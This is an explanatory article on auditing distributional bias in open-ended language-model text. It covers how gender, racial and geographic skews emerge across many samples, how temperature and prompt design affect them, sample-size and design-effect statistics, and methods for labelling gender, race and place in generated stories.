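# Distributional bias in open-ended text generation: measuring geographic and occupational skew

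## What distributional bias is and how it differs from a biased answer

Distributional bias is a skew in a language model's writing that appears only across many texts. The sentence "the nurse finished her shift" is unobjectionable because many nurses are women and the sentence needed some pronoun. But if a model is asked for 1,000 short stories about a nurse and makes the nurse a woman in every one, the stories as a group are skewed. A thousand stories with none set outside the United States would also need an explanation, even though a single story set in Boston would not.

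Distributional bias arises in open-ended generation, where many different texts would be acceptable, such as a story, a biography or a character profile. An examiner can mark each reply to a question about the capital of Peru, but there is no right answer against which to mark a story about a nurse. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fictional character has no true gender or race for the model to get wrong, so no single character is an error. An auditor can, however, judge the pattern over repeated requests.

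Such patterns can be extreme without anyone noticing them in ordinary use. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) reports on 23,800 stories that six models wrote about animals with human traits. In 57.2% of them, the animal had no gender or was called "it". Of the rest, 9,673 had a masculine animal and 513 a feminine one. A parent who asks for one bedtime story about a fox will usually get a male fox or a fox called "it", and has no reason to object.

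### One text is one draw

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, the paper that introduced DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, give the standard formula for a whole text X made of n tokens:

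P(X) = P(X₁) × P(X₂ | X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

The model defines a probability distribution over all possible texts, and a prompt narrows it to the texts that could follow that prompt. To produce a story, the software usually picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The finished story is one draw from the distribution.

The probability that the model's nurse is a woman is the total probability, in that distribution, of all the stories in which she is. There are far too many possible stories to add up, so auditors estimate this probability by sampling many stories and counting. The resulting shares, of women and men or of countries, are the composition of the model's outputs to that prompt. A single story is weak evidence of that composition. A model that made half its nurses men would still produce a woman in a single story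 half the time, but it would produce ten women in only about one in a thousand sets of ten stories.

The composition also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. In the standard formula, given in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026), the probability of drawing a token v is proportional to exp(z/τ), where z is the model's raw score for v and τ is the temperature. Suppose the only possible next words after "The nurse finished" are "her" and "his", with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, a ratio of 4 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the ratio is squared to 16 to 1, and "her" comes up 94% of the time. At 0.2 it rises to the fifth power, 1,024 to 1, and "his" comes up about once in a thousand draws. A low temperature can therefore turn a moderate skew into a near-certainty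 even though the model itself is unchanged, which is one reason Gadhia and colleagues ran every prompt at four temperatures between 0.2 and 1.0. Outside auditors cannot always vary the temperature. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature the user sets, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*.

Training shapes the probabilities. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant through post-training. In OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data and intermediate versions are public, post-training has three stages. The model first learns from about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses (supervised fine-tuning). It then learns from pairs of responses in which one is preferred (direct preference optimization). Finally, it undergoes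 reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

Each training stage changes the distribution of outputs, and in OLMo 3 the outputs become more concentrated after each one. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked the fine-tuned version 30 times to choose a random popular butterfly, and it answered "monarch" every time. The monarch is a good answer to the question, so only the repeated draws show that the choice wasn't random. The researchers gave each version of the model 4,442 requests of this kind. Before post-training, one answer made up more than 65% of the draws on 17.8% of the requests. By the end of post-training, this was true of 51.5% of the requests. For two commercial models, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 77.7% and 54.5%.

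### How the definition took shape

Researchers were measuring skews of this sort before they had settled on a name for them. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) had language models complete sentences that began with one of ten templates, five about occupation ("XYZ worked as") and five about respect ("XYZ was known for"). They replaced XYZ with "the woman", "the man", "the Black person" or one of three other phrases. Among the examples they printed from OpenAI's GPT-2, the man worked as a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart and the woman worked as a prostitute.

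Some of those continuations are offensive on their own, but Sheng and colleagues called a model biased only if it systematically portrays one group more favorably than another. To measure this, they drew 500 continuations for each group in each context and scored them for regard, which is how much esteem a text gives the people it describes. Regard differs from sentiment, the general tone of a text. For example, "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" is cheerful in tone but low in regard. With GPT-2 and the occupation templates, continuations about women, Black people and gay people had more negative regard than those about men, White people and straight people. With the respect templates, continuations about men had more negative regard than those about women. The sizes of these gaps are approximate because the scores came from an automatic classifier that was trained on 212 hand-labeled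 sentences and was just under 80% accurate.

Ten handwritten templates are also a narrow set of prompts. Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) worried that handpicked prompts could misrepresent how a model behaves on natural text, so they took the prompts for *BOLD* from English Wikipedia. The dataset contains 23,679 sentence beginnings of six to nine words, such as "A flight nurse is a registered", and covers 43 groups across profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology. Since each beginning came from a real sentence, they could compare the model's continuation with the human-written one.

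In *BOLD*, Dhamala and colleagues concluded that most of the models they tested were more biased than Wikipedia, but their counts for professions are less clear-cut. Based on gendered words in sentences about science and technology, they classified 127 of GPT-2's continuations as male and 17 as female, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Wikipedia was more skewed, with 54 male sentences and 6 female, or 9 to 1. In arts and entertainment, GPT-2 was more skewed, at 2.2 to 1 compared with Wikipedia's 1.5 to 1. These ratios rest on a small part of the data. Over all professions, only 6.57% of the texts were classified as either male or female, and the Wikipedia ratio for science and technology comes from 60 of 4,153 sentences. *BOLD* did establish a method of prompting models with ordinary text and comparing the distribution of their outputs with that of human-written text.

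The definition now in use comes from the Gopher paper. Rae and colleagues call biases distributional if they are "not apparent in a single sample, but emerge over many samples". Their example is "The woman is a nurse", which is harmless as a sentence and can become a problem if the model ties women disproportionately to certain occupations. (In their own tests of gender and occupation, larger models were not consistently less biased than small ones.)

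*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022), by a group of the same DeepMind researchers, distinguishes an instance harm, which a single output does, from a distributional harm, which outputs do in aggregate. A slur is an instance harm. "He was a doctor" is not, but a model that makes doctors male more often than any other gender, when nothing in the context calls for it, could be doing distributional harm. A filter that inspects outputs one at a time can help developers try to eliminate slurs, but it can't catch a skew, because each text would pass. Rauh and colleagues classed only four of the 17 benchmarks they tabulated as tests of instance harm. Their category of distributional harm is broad, though, and covers any comparison between groups over many outputs, including differences in tone or accuracy.

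Researchers distinguish two kinds of harm. A system does representational harm when it portrays or refers to people in a negative, stereotypical or otherwise unfair way because of their identity. It does allocative harm (many authors write "allocational") when it distributes resources, opportunities or services, such as jobs or loans, inequitably. In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) observe that representational harm can perpetuate allocative harm. This is plausible, but Rauh and colleagues found no benchmarks that measured allocation directly, so the benchmarks of the time could not show it.

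Erasure, the failure to recognize that a group exists, is a form of representational harm that can be hard to detect by reading texts one by one. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) note that erasure is hard to identify because it often consists in a lack of representation. Any reader can spot their example, a sentence denying that bisexuality is real, but a thousand stories can leave out bisexual characters entirely without containing such a sentence.

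### When one answer is already biased

Much of the best-known work on bias about places looks for faults that can appear in a single answer. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) had five models rate locations around the world from 0.0 to 9.9 on traits such as their residents' intelligence and morality. The ratings tended to rise with infant survival, a proxy for prosperity, with a rank correlation of up to 0.70. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million forced choices, such as which of two countries has smarter people, and used the answers to build rankings. Much of Africa ranked at the bottom for smartness.

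An answer to a question like that is a claim about the people of a country, and it is objectionable the first time the model gives it. Repeating the question adds little. Kerche and colleagues got the same answer 97% of the time when they asked again, and they needed their millions of queries to cover all the pairs of places and topics. They also told the model it had to pick one, which they acknowledge suppresses the nuance and hedging a user would normally see. They suggest open-ended questions as a next step.

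Low bias in answers to direct questions is weak evidence of low bias in stories. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, compared three tasks and found that bias increased with the freedom of the format, from exam-style questions with fixed answers, to explanations of a term, to stories. GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, still showed clear gender and racial bias in its stories. A model can learn to decline a question about which nation is smarter, but it has no reason to decline a request for a story about an engineer, and it may well give the engineer a gender and a hometown.

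### Who appears, and how the text portrays them

Bias in open-ended text can refer to who or where appears when the prompt leaves that open, or to how the text portrays a person or place that the prompt has named. Zheng and colleagues distinguish the two by what the prompt specifies. If it asks for "a CEO in the United States", gender is an unspecified attribute and the model fills it in, so an auditor can study the gender composition of the outputs. If it asks for a female CEO, gender is a specified attribute, so every character should be a woman and only the portrayal can vary.

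Gadhia and colleagues examined both questions in one experiment. They wrote short profiles of workers in 15 occupations, with and without a university degree, and had four successive versions of OLMo 3 write a story about each. In the "gender-given" setting, the profile stated the worker's gender. In the "gender-assumed" setting, it did not, and the researchers used a classifier to identify the gender from the story. Each setting yielded 9,600 stories. When the profile stated a gender, post-training did more to vary the content of stories about men than of stories about women. This difference largely disappeared when the model chose the gender.

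The same distinction applies to the earlier studies. Sheng and colleagues named the group in every prompt, so they measured portrayal, even though their title sounds like a finding about who does which job. *BOLD* is mixed because its profession prompts mostly leave gender open, while its gender prompts name a particular actor, such as Alice Faye, and the researchers then score the tone of the generated text.

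The questions also call for different comparisons. For portrayal, an auditor can compare stories about women with stories about men, because the prompts differ only in that one word. Composition has no built-in comparison, so an auditor who finds that 90% of the nurses in a model's stories are women must choose a reference share before judging whether that is too many.

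## Choosing the prompts and drawing enough samples

A figure such as "90% of the nurses are women" describes a model's answers to particular prompts at particular settings. The same model may produce a different share if an auditor rewords the request, asks for a profile instead of a story, or lowers the temperature. The auditor therefore has to decide which prompts and settings the figure should describe before generating any text, and then draw enough samples to estimate it with useful precision.

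### Sentence stubs and realistic tasks

The prompt that needs the least computation is a sentence stub such as "The nurse is". If the developer gives access to the model's next-word probabilities, the auditor can compare the total probability of "she" and other female words with the total for male words. This takes one run of the model per occupation and involves no sampling error. But few people use a language model to finish a sentence. They ask for stories, lesson materials or customer profiles, and in a text of several hundred words, a first name, a pronoun or a mention of a husband may indicate the character's gender.

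Stub results also change with details that seem minor. Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) measured how much more toxic GPT-2's text was after prompts about women than after prompts about men in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*. The prompts were either Wikipedia sentence beginnings from *BOLD* or short templates such as "The woman is the most". When the model added ten tokens, the women-to-men ratio was 1.07 with *BOLD* and 1.27 with the templates. At 50 tokens, the ratios were 1.43 and 1.23, so the prompt set that had shown less bias now showed more. These prompts named the group, so they tested portrayal. Akyürek and colleagues suggested also testing composition by reversing the prompts, using a stub such as "Math is difficult for" and looking for gendered words in the completion.

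### Whether short tests predict long ones

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared a stub test with three tasks that people plausibly give to models. Their stub was the name of an occupation followed by "is". They ran it for 40 occupations, half with mostly female workers and half with mostly male ones. For each occupation they added up the probabilities of 11 male words and 11 female words and rescaled the two totals to sum to 1. Writing m for the male total and f for the female total, they calculated three standard metrics, each an average over the occupations:

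- Neutrality is the average of |m − f|, the distance from an even split in either direction.
- Skew is the average of m − f. It is positive if the model favors men overall and negative if it favors women.
- Stereotype is the average of s − a, where s is the total for the gender that holds most jobs in the occupation and a is the total for the other gender.

The metrics can give conflicting results. If a model tested only on nurses and engineers writes 90% of the nurses as women and 90% of the engineers as men, its neutrality score is 0.8, its skew is 0 and its stereotype score is 0.8. If it writes 90% of both groups as women, its neutrality score is still 0.8, but its skew is −0.8 and its stereotype score is 0.

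For the realistic tasks, Lum and colleagues asked for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the occupation, a short persona of a worker who uses some product, and a paragraph for people learning English. They drew 30 texts per occupation and task from most models and 64 from Google's Flan-PaLM models. They dropped texts without gendered pronouns and counted each remaining text as male if more than half of those pronouns were male, and as female otherwise. They then put the resulting shares into the same three formulas.

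They tested nine models, all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4 and Mixtral did not provide next-word probabilities, so the comparison between the stub and the realistic tasks covers the other seven. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means that the two tests rank the models in the same order and −1 means that the orders are reversed.

| Metric | Bedtime stories | Personas | English exercises |
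|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | −0.07 | −0.25 | 0.18 |
| Skew | 0.57 | 0.54 | −0.39 |
| Stereotype | 0.36 | −0.36 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. A developer who used the stub test to pick the least biased of the seven models would have chosen the wrong one for all nine combinations of metric and task.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because all nine correlations come from the same seven models. With so few models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so the tests could have missed a fairly strong relationship. Someone choosing at random would also miss all nine about a quarter of the time. Sampling noise particularly affects the neutrality scores, because chance departures from an even split count as bias in both directions. With 30 texts per occupation, a model with a 50% chance of making each character a man would still score about 0.14 on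 average. The results support Lum and colleagues' conclusion that there is not yet evidence to justify using stub tests as proxies, but they don't prove that such tests are useless for comparing models.

The stub test did better at ranking occupations within one model. Lum and colleagues ordered the 40 occupations from most male to most female for each of three Llama-2 models. When they averaged over ten wordings of every prompt, the correlations between the stub ordering and the realistic ones ranged from 0.33 to 0.66. With a single wording, they ranged from 0.05 to 0.68. A stub can therefore show roughly which occupations a model associates with women, especially if the auditor tries several stubs.

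The realistic tasks were no better at predicting one another. Averaged over the three metrics, the correlation was 0.04 between bedtime stories and personas, 0.06 between bedtime stories and English exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises. Length is unlikely to be the only reason, because the persona prompt listed gender among the details to include and the exercise prompt asked for many pronouns, while the bedtime prompt mentioned neither.

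An auditor should test the task that the model will actually perform. The maker of a bedtime-story app, for example, should generate bedtime stories. Someone auditing a general-purpose assistant needs several tasks and should report each separately, because an average over tasks may describe none of them. Lum and colleagues suggest drawing on collections of real conversations, and acknowledge that nobody has validated their own three tasks as realistic.

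### Leaving the attribute out or asking for it

The auditor also has to decide whether the prompt should mention the attribute. Zheng and colleagues use the term spontaneous composition for the shares of each gender or race that appear when the prompt leaves the attribute out, which is what a person who simply asks for a story will read. They use elicited composition for the shares that appear when the prompt requires the model to state the attribute, as when a company has a model fill in a form with a box for gender.

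van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, used the form. They asked four models for profiles of American workers in 41 occupations and had each model return seven fields, two of which were gender and ethnicity. This makes counting easy, and fewer than 1% of the outputs were malformed.

Some attributes are so rarely explicit in generated text that an auditor has little choice but to ask for them in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had six models write about people in 12 countries and six occupations. English pronouns indicated the character's gender in nearly every text. When the researchers didn't ask for race in the prompt, a typical set of 30 texts had none that described the character's race explicitly enough to match it to a census category. When they did ask, 80% to 100% of the texts in a typical set did so, depending on the model.

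Asking a model to state a character's gender can change which gender it chooses, though. In a further experiment, Zheng and colleagues had the six models create nurses, engineers and chief executives in four countries under several prompts, with 180 characters per model and prompt. When the prompt didn't ask for gender, 79% of the characters from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash were women. The share fell to 48% when the prompt asked for gender alone, and was 67% when it asked for gender, race, religion and sexual orientation together. For Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, the share rose from 57% when the prompt didn't ask for gender to 79% when it asked for gender alone and 86% when it asked for all four. The other four models made at least 88% of their characters women under all three prompts.

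Because the two models moved in opposite directions, no general correction can turn an elicited share into a spontaneous one. An auditor who can measure race only by asking the model to state it should report the result as elicited, and should not assume that stories written without that request have the same racial composition. Auditors face the same choice with places. They can record where a story happens to be set or tell the model to name the country.

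The language of the prompt also affects the output. Zheng and colleagues gave one model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, matching prompts in English and Chinese. Women made up 68% of its characters in English and 43% in Chinese. Switching from a neutral English wording to a more realistic one changed the composition much less.

### A fresh conversation for every sample

Each sample should come from a new conversation. *B-score* (2025) asked a model the same multiple-choice question 30 times in separate conversations, and also repeatedly within one conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers. An option's score is its share of answers across the separate conversations minus its share in the single conversation. A high positive score means the model chooses the option much more often when it can't see its earlier answers.

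An auditor who asked for 30 stories in one chat could get a varied cast that 30 separate users would never see. Van der Linden and colleagues sent every request in its own context to keep models from balancing their outputs this way.

### What temperature does to the shares

Lowering the temperature widens any existing gap, as in the example of "her" and "his". The table shows the results of the same formula for other starting shares.

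| Share at temperature 1 | At 0.7 | At 0.5 | At 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64% | 69% | 88% |
| 70% | 77% | 84% | 99% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Moderate skews change most, because an even split stays even and an extreme one has little room to grow. The figures in the table are exact only when a single token determines the character's gender. In a long story, many earlier choices influence it, so the share may not match the table.

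Lowering the temperature can also shift averages over many prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example about test scores that also applies to gender. Suppose the probability of a female character varies evenly from one third to 1 across a set of occupations. At temperature 1, two thirds of the characters are women. At temperature 0, the model always picks the more likely gender, so all characters are women in occupations where the probability is above one half and men where it is below. Three quarters of the occupations are above one half, so the overall share of women rises to 75%.

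Changing the sampling temperature can have little effect on an average. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write stories about workers in 60 occupations. Women were the protagonists in 78.6% of the stories at temperature 1 and in 81.7% when the model always took the most likely token. But a model that always takes the most likely token writes the same story every time it gets the same prompt, so an auditor who looked only at the average would miss the loss of all variety within each prompt.

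Temperature also doesn't matter for every task. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) used models to simulate people's preferences and found that lowering the temperature to 0.2 had no significant effect on how often the simulated distribution differed from the real one. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that higher temperatures made simulated survey answers more varied, but when Microsoft's Phi-3 was told to answer as a member of a demographic group, its answers still varied too little.

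The sensible default is the temperature of the product under audit. Van der Linden and colleagues kept the default settings to approximate what typical users and developers get. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the aim is to study the model at that lower setting. If an auditor doesn't know which temperature a product uses, running the prompts at two or three settings will show whether the conclusion depends on temperature.

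Some models have other settings that matter as much. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. At each step, the default software for one such model, LLaDA, proposes a word for every blank and keeps the proposals with the highest probability. If it proposes "she" where "he" was more probable, it is less likely to keep the word. Che and colleagues found that LLaDA assigned a 66% probability to a story's manager being a woman, but wrote a female manager in only 21% of stories. Raising the temperature hardly helped. For such a model, an auditor has to report the rule for keeping words along with the temperature.

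### Recording the model version

A product name does not fully identify what an auditor tested. Zheng and colleagues logged the exact model identifier, the hosting company, the date, the length limit and the setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. When they compared prompts, they generated new texts for all of them so that differences in the results could not come from differences in dates.

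Two hosting services supplied the texts from Qwen3.7-Max, in proportions that varied between prompts, so the different mix of hosts might explain part of the rise from 57% to 86%. Gemini 3.5 Flash ran on one service throughout, so its figures don't have this weakness.

### How many samples

With n independent samples and an observed share p, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

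The margin of error is widest when the share is 50%. At that share, 30 samples give a margin of about 18 percentage points, 100 give 10, 1,000 give 3 and 10,000 give 1. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples. Comparing two shares takes more samples than estimating one, because both are uncertain. If two models each write 100 stories and both make about half the characters women, the margin on the difference between them is 14 points.

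In these formulas, n is the number of texts from which the auditor can determine the attribute. If a model writes 300 stories and only a tenth of them reveal the character's race, n is 30 for race.

The formula fails at extreme shares, and shares of 0% and 100% are common in audits of distributional bias. If none of 30 stories has a male nurse, p and the margin are both 0, which implies certainty that the model never writes one. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulations to show that the formula's intervals are too narrow for small samples in general. With 100 samples, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative available in common statistics software.

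For zero cases in 30, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 11%. A rougher rule puts the upper limit at 3/n when an event never occurs in n samples, which here is 10%. If 10% of the nurses a model wrote about were men, a set of 30 stories would still include no male nurses about 4% of the time. By the 3/n rule, an auditor needs about 300 stories, none of them set in Africa, to say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of a model's stories take place there.

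### Samples from one prompt resemble each other

All these figures hold only if the samples are drawn independently from the population of texts the auditor cares about. If that population is "bedtime stories about workers", 50 stories from one prompt about a nurse don't count as 50 independent samples, since most of them will feature a woman because the prompt specifies a nurse. Pollsters have the same problem when they interview everyone on a few streets.

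The standard correction divides the number of samples by the design effect. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula in the context of language models:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of samples per prompt, and ρ is the intra-prompt correlation, the fraction of the total variation that comes from differences between prompts. ρ is 0 when all prompts have the same composition, and 1 when each prompt gives the same answer every time, so that a second sample from it adds no information.

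Suppose an auditor writes 20 prompts, draws 50 samples from each and finds a correlation of 0.3 between samples from the same prompt. If the overall share is 50%, the shares for individual prompts typically differ from it by about 27 points. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 1,000 samples give about as much precision as 64 independent ones. The margin of error is therefore 12 points, while the simple formula would give 3.

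Corrections of this size occur in practice. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct margin was three times the naive one. Even a tiny correlation matters if the groups are large. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, the typical correlation within the subjects of an exam-style benchmark was only 0.001, but each subject had about 859 questions, so the typical design effect was 1.88.

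### Spending a fixed budget

If an auditor can afford 1,000 texts and the correlation is 0.3, the way they are divided among prompts makes a large difference:

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Equivalent independent samples | Margin at a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 64 | 12 points |
| 50 | 20 | 149 | 8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 270 | 6 points |
| 200 | 5 | 455 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3 points |

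Drawing more samples per prompt cannot make up for having too few prompts. At this correlation, 20 prompts can never give more precision than 67 independent samples, however many texts the auditor draws from each. Miller calculates the diminishing returns for a similar case. Compared with one sample per prompt, two samples cut the variance by a third and six cut it by five ninths, but no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds.

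One sample per prompt is rarely the best plan, however, because good prompts take time to write and check, and because the auditor can't measure the correlation, ρ, from single samples. A formula from survey statistics gives the best number of samples per prompt as √(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ), where c is the cost of a new prompt divided by the cost of a sample. If a new prompt costs as much as 20 samples and the correlation is 0.3, the auditor should draw about seven samples per prompt.

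The correlation varies a great deal with what the auditor measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) drew 100 responses from each of 12 models to each of ten creative prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 36% of the variation in originality, and repeated sampling accounted for 11%. For the quantity of output, the figures were 4% and 34%. For a single model, these shares imply correlations of very roughly 0.8 for originality and 0.1 for quantity. At 0.8, the 1,000 samples from 20 prompts would provide as much information as 25 independent samples, and at 0.1 as much as 169. A figure from a study of originality is not a sound basis for planning an audit of gender, so a small pilot with several samples from each of a few dozen prompts is a good use of the first part of the budget.

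Extra prompts can be new tasks, new occupations or paraphrases. Paraphrases help only if they keep the task the same. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this a condition for averaging over wordings, and separates the variation that averaging reduces from the variation that it doesn't. An auditor can reduce the effect of any particular wording or draw by averaging over more wordings and draws. Drawing more texts at one setting doesn't reduce the effects of the temperature or the choice of model, so the report should show results for each setting tested.

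The advice to favor prompts over samples reverses when the auditor cares about one prompt in particular. If an app sends the same hidden instruction to the model every time, every sample should use that instruction. Measuring how often each prompt returns its most common answer also requires many samples per prompt. Van der Linden and colleagues drew 10,000 profiles per occupation from three of their models and 1,000 from the fourth, all with one template. For a given occupation, 10,000 profiles are enough to estimate the gender share to within a percentage point for that template, but they can't show how much the share would change with different wording, as van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge.

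## Reading gender, race and place off the generated text

To count the women among a thousand fictional nurses, an auditor first needs a person or program to label the nurse's gender in each story. Some stories state the gender, some only hint at it and some give no clue. The rules for labelling these cases affect the final percentage, so the auditor should settle and test them before counting.

### Gender

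The simplest rule for inferring gender from a text is to go by the majority of its gendered words, as Lum and colleagues did with pronouns. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) had three models write personas and biographies of workers in 63 occupations, then counted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs." and "Mr." Anyone can check how such a rule classified a text, and it was right more than 99.6% of the time on texts whose prompts stated a gender.

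That was an easy test, because generated text usually makes a character's gender clear when the prompt asks for a woman. When the prompt left gender open, the rule could label 98.2% of the texts from Meta's Llama 3.1, 94.3% from GPT-4o-mini and only 80.5% from GPT-3.5.

Pronoun counts can't identify the gender of a first-person narrator. Gadhia and colleagues found that 15.9% of their stories with a stated gender were first-person narratives without gendered pronouns. Counts can also mislead when other people appear, since a story about a male nurse and his mother may contain more "she" than "he". Coreference resolution fixes this by linking each name and pronoun to the person it refers to. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) needed it in *Laissez-Faire Harms* because many of their prompts asked for two characters, such as a doctor and a patient. They trained GPT-3.5 for the task on 150 hand-labeled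 examples. On 4,600 test texts, 98.0% of the gender references it reported were correct (precision), and it found 97.0% of the gender references in the texts (recall).

Gadhia and colleagues used a language model, Flan-T5, to classify the first-person stories as "male", "female" or "none" using names, titles and pronouns. On 9,600 stories whose prompts stated a gender, its label matched the prompt for 90.5%, was "none" for 4.0% and was the other gender for 5.5%. Some of these mismatches may not be classifier errors, because the model that wrote the story may not have used the gender in the prompt.

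A classifier can label more texts than a word count can, but the auditor can't easily see why it chose a label. If an unnamed mechanic tells a story in the first person, the classifier may label the narrator male because of the job, and the audit will then mistake the classifier's stereotype for one in the generated text. Larger models can also make this sort of error. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on 211 short biographies, changing only the name in each. The models' answers to forced-choice questions about traits such as employability reflected racial stereotypes.

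Zheng and colleagues tried to prevent such guesses by requiring their model judge to support every label with a phrase about the main character, copied from the text. Names, occupations, nationality and clothing did not count as evidence. Under these rules, "Maya led the engineering review" leaves Maya's gender unspecified.

To check this extractor, one of the researchers labeled 432 outputs without seeing its answers. Against those labels, its precision was 0.905 and its recall 0.945. These figures combine gender, race, religion and sexual orientation, so they don't show how well it did on race alone. Because only one person labeled the outputs, the check also can't measure how often two careful readers would have disagreed.

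### Race

Race is harder to read than gender because no English pronoun indicates it. An auditor can prompt the model to label the character's race, infer it from the character's name, or rely only on explicit statements in the text.

Asking produces a label for most texts, but the result is an elicited composition, not a spontaneous one.

Names are worth using because they are often the only racial cue a reader gets. In the 500,000 texts that Shieh and colleagues collected, 90.9% of responses referred to people by first name only. Readers do take names as a cue. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), human raters saw 198 texts with invented full names and mostly identified the race and gender the researchers had intended. "Jada Williams" and "Naomi Green", both meant as Black names, were among the more ambiguous.

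Shieh and colleagues turned names into numbers by fractional counting. Their main source was a file of 27.4 million Florida voters who had reported their own race. For each first name, they calculated:

share of a race for a name = people with that name and race / all people with that name

If 60% of the voters with a certain name are White, 30% are Black and 10% are Hispanic, each character with that name adds 0.6 to the White total, 0.3 to the Black total and 0.1 to the Hispanic total. Assigning every such character to the most common group would count them all as White. The datasets covered 99.98% of the names in the stories.

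The main objection is that the formula describes Floridians, and fictional characters are not a random sample of Floridians. Shieh and colleagues give "Joy" as a name that people of any race might have. If a model called every heroine Joy, fractional counting would report a racially mixed cast, though readers would notice no variety. The choice of file matters for the same reason. White people make up 64% of the voter file but 82% of a mortgage-applicant file that the researchers decided not to use, so the same stories would look Whiter with the second file.

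Names also identify some groups better than others. *Marked Personas* (2023) stated each character's race in the prompt and looked for words that distinguished each group's stories. For Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern characters, these included names such as Mei, Juan and Hassan. For Black characters, they included Tyler and Nathaniel, which are also common among White Americans. An auditor with only the names would probably miss many of the Black characters. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing distinctive names, as *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* did with 40 per group. An auditor has to work with whatever names the model produces.

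Asking a language model to make the inference may not work either. In *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game* (2024), the instruction-tuned models refused to infer race from names, even though names affected their behavior in the experiment.

Accepting only explicit statements avoids this guesswork but leaves few texts to count. When Zheng and colleagues did not ask for race, they could match only nine texts to a census category, even in the most explicit set of 30. Those few may also be unrepresentative, because writers tend to mention what departs from the default, a pattern linguists call markedness. Suppose a model writes 900 stories about White characters without ever mentioning race, and 100 about Black characters, mentioning race in half of them. An auditor who accepts only explicit evidence will count just those 50 stories and conclude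 that every character is Black.

When the prompt doesn't ask for race, inferring it from characters' names is the more useful method, provided the auditor reports the result as the race that names suggest and repeats the count with another name file. Explicit statements of race are better evidence about any single character, but a poor basis for estimating the racial composition of the whole set of characters.

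### Place

The crudest way to find a story's location is to search for country names. Col and Chan (2026) did this in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* to see whether models mention a user's country when the software tells them where the user is. They call the result a conservative lower bound because exact matching misses slang and cultural references. It can also miss cities. One model given Kyrgyzstan as the location wrote about residents of Bishkek, and a search for "Kyrgyzstan" would find that text only if the country's name also appeared in it.

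String matching gives a lower bound on how many texts refer to a place only if the matches are real. Col and Chan also accepted any word of more than three letters from a country's name, so the word "south" could count as a reference to South Africa. False matches were rare in their data, since at most 0.8% of texts matched when the models received no location. But they searched each text for only one country, while an auditor who doesn't know the setting in advance has to search for all of them. If the search for each country produces a false match in 0.04% of texts, searching for 193 countries will produce about eight false matches per 100 texts.

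Named-entity recognition reduces these errors by using context to mark the names of people, places and organizations. It can often distinguish an engineer called Jordan from the country. The auditor can then look up each place in a gazetteer, a list of places and their locations, to link Bishkek to Kyrgyzstan, for example.

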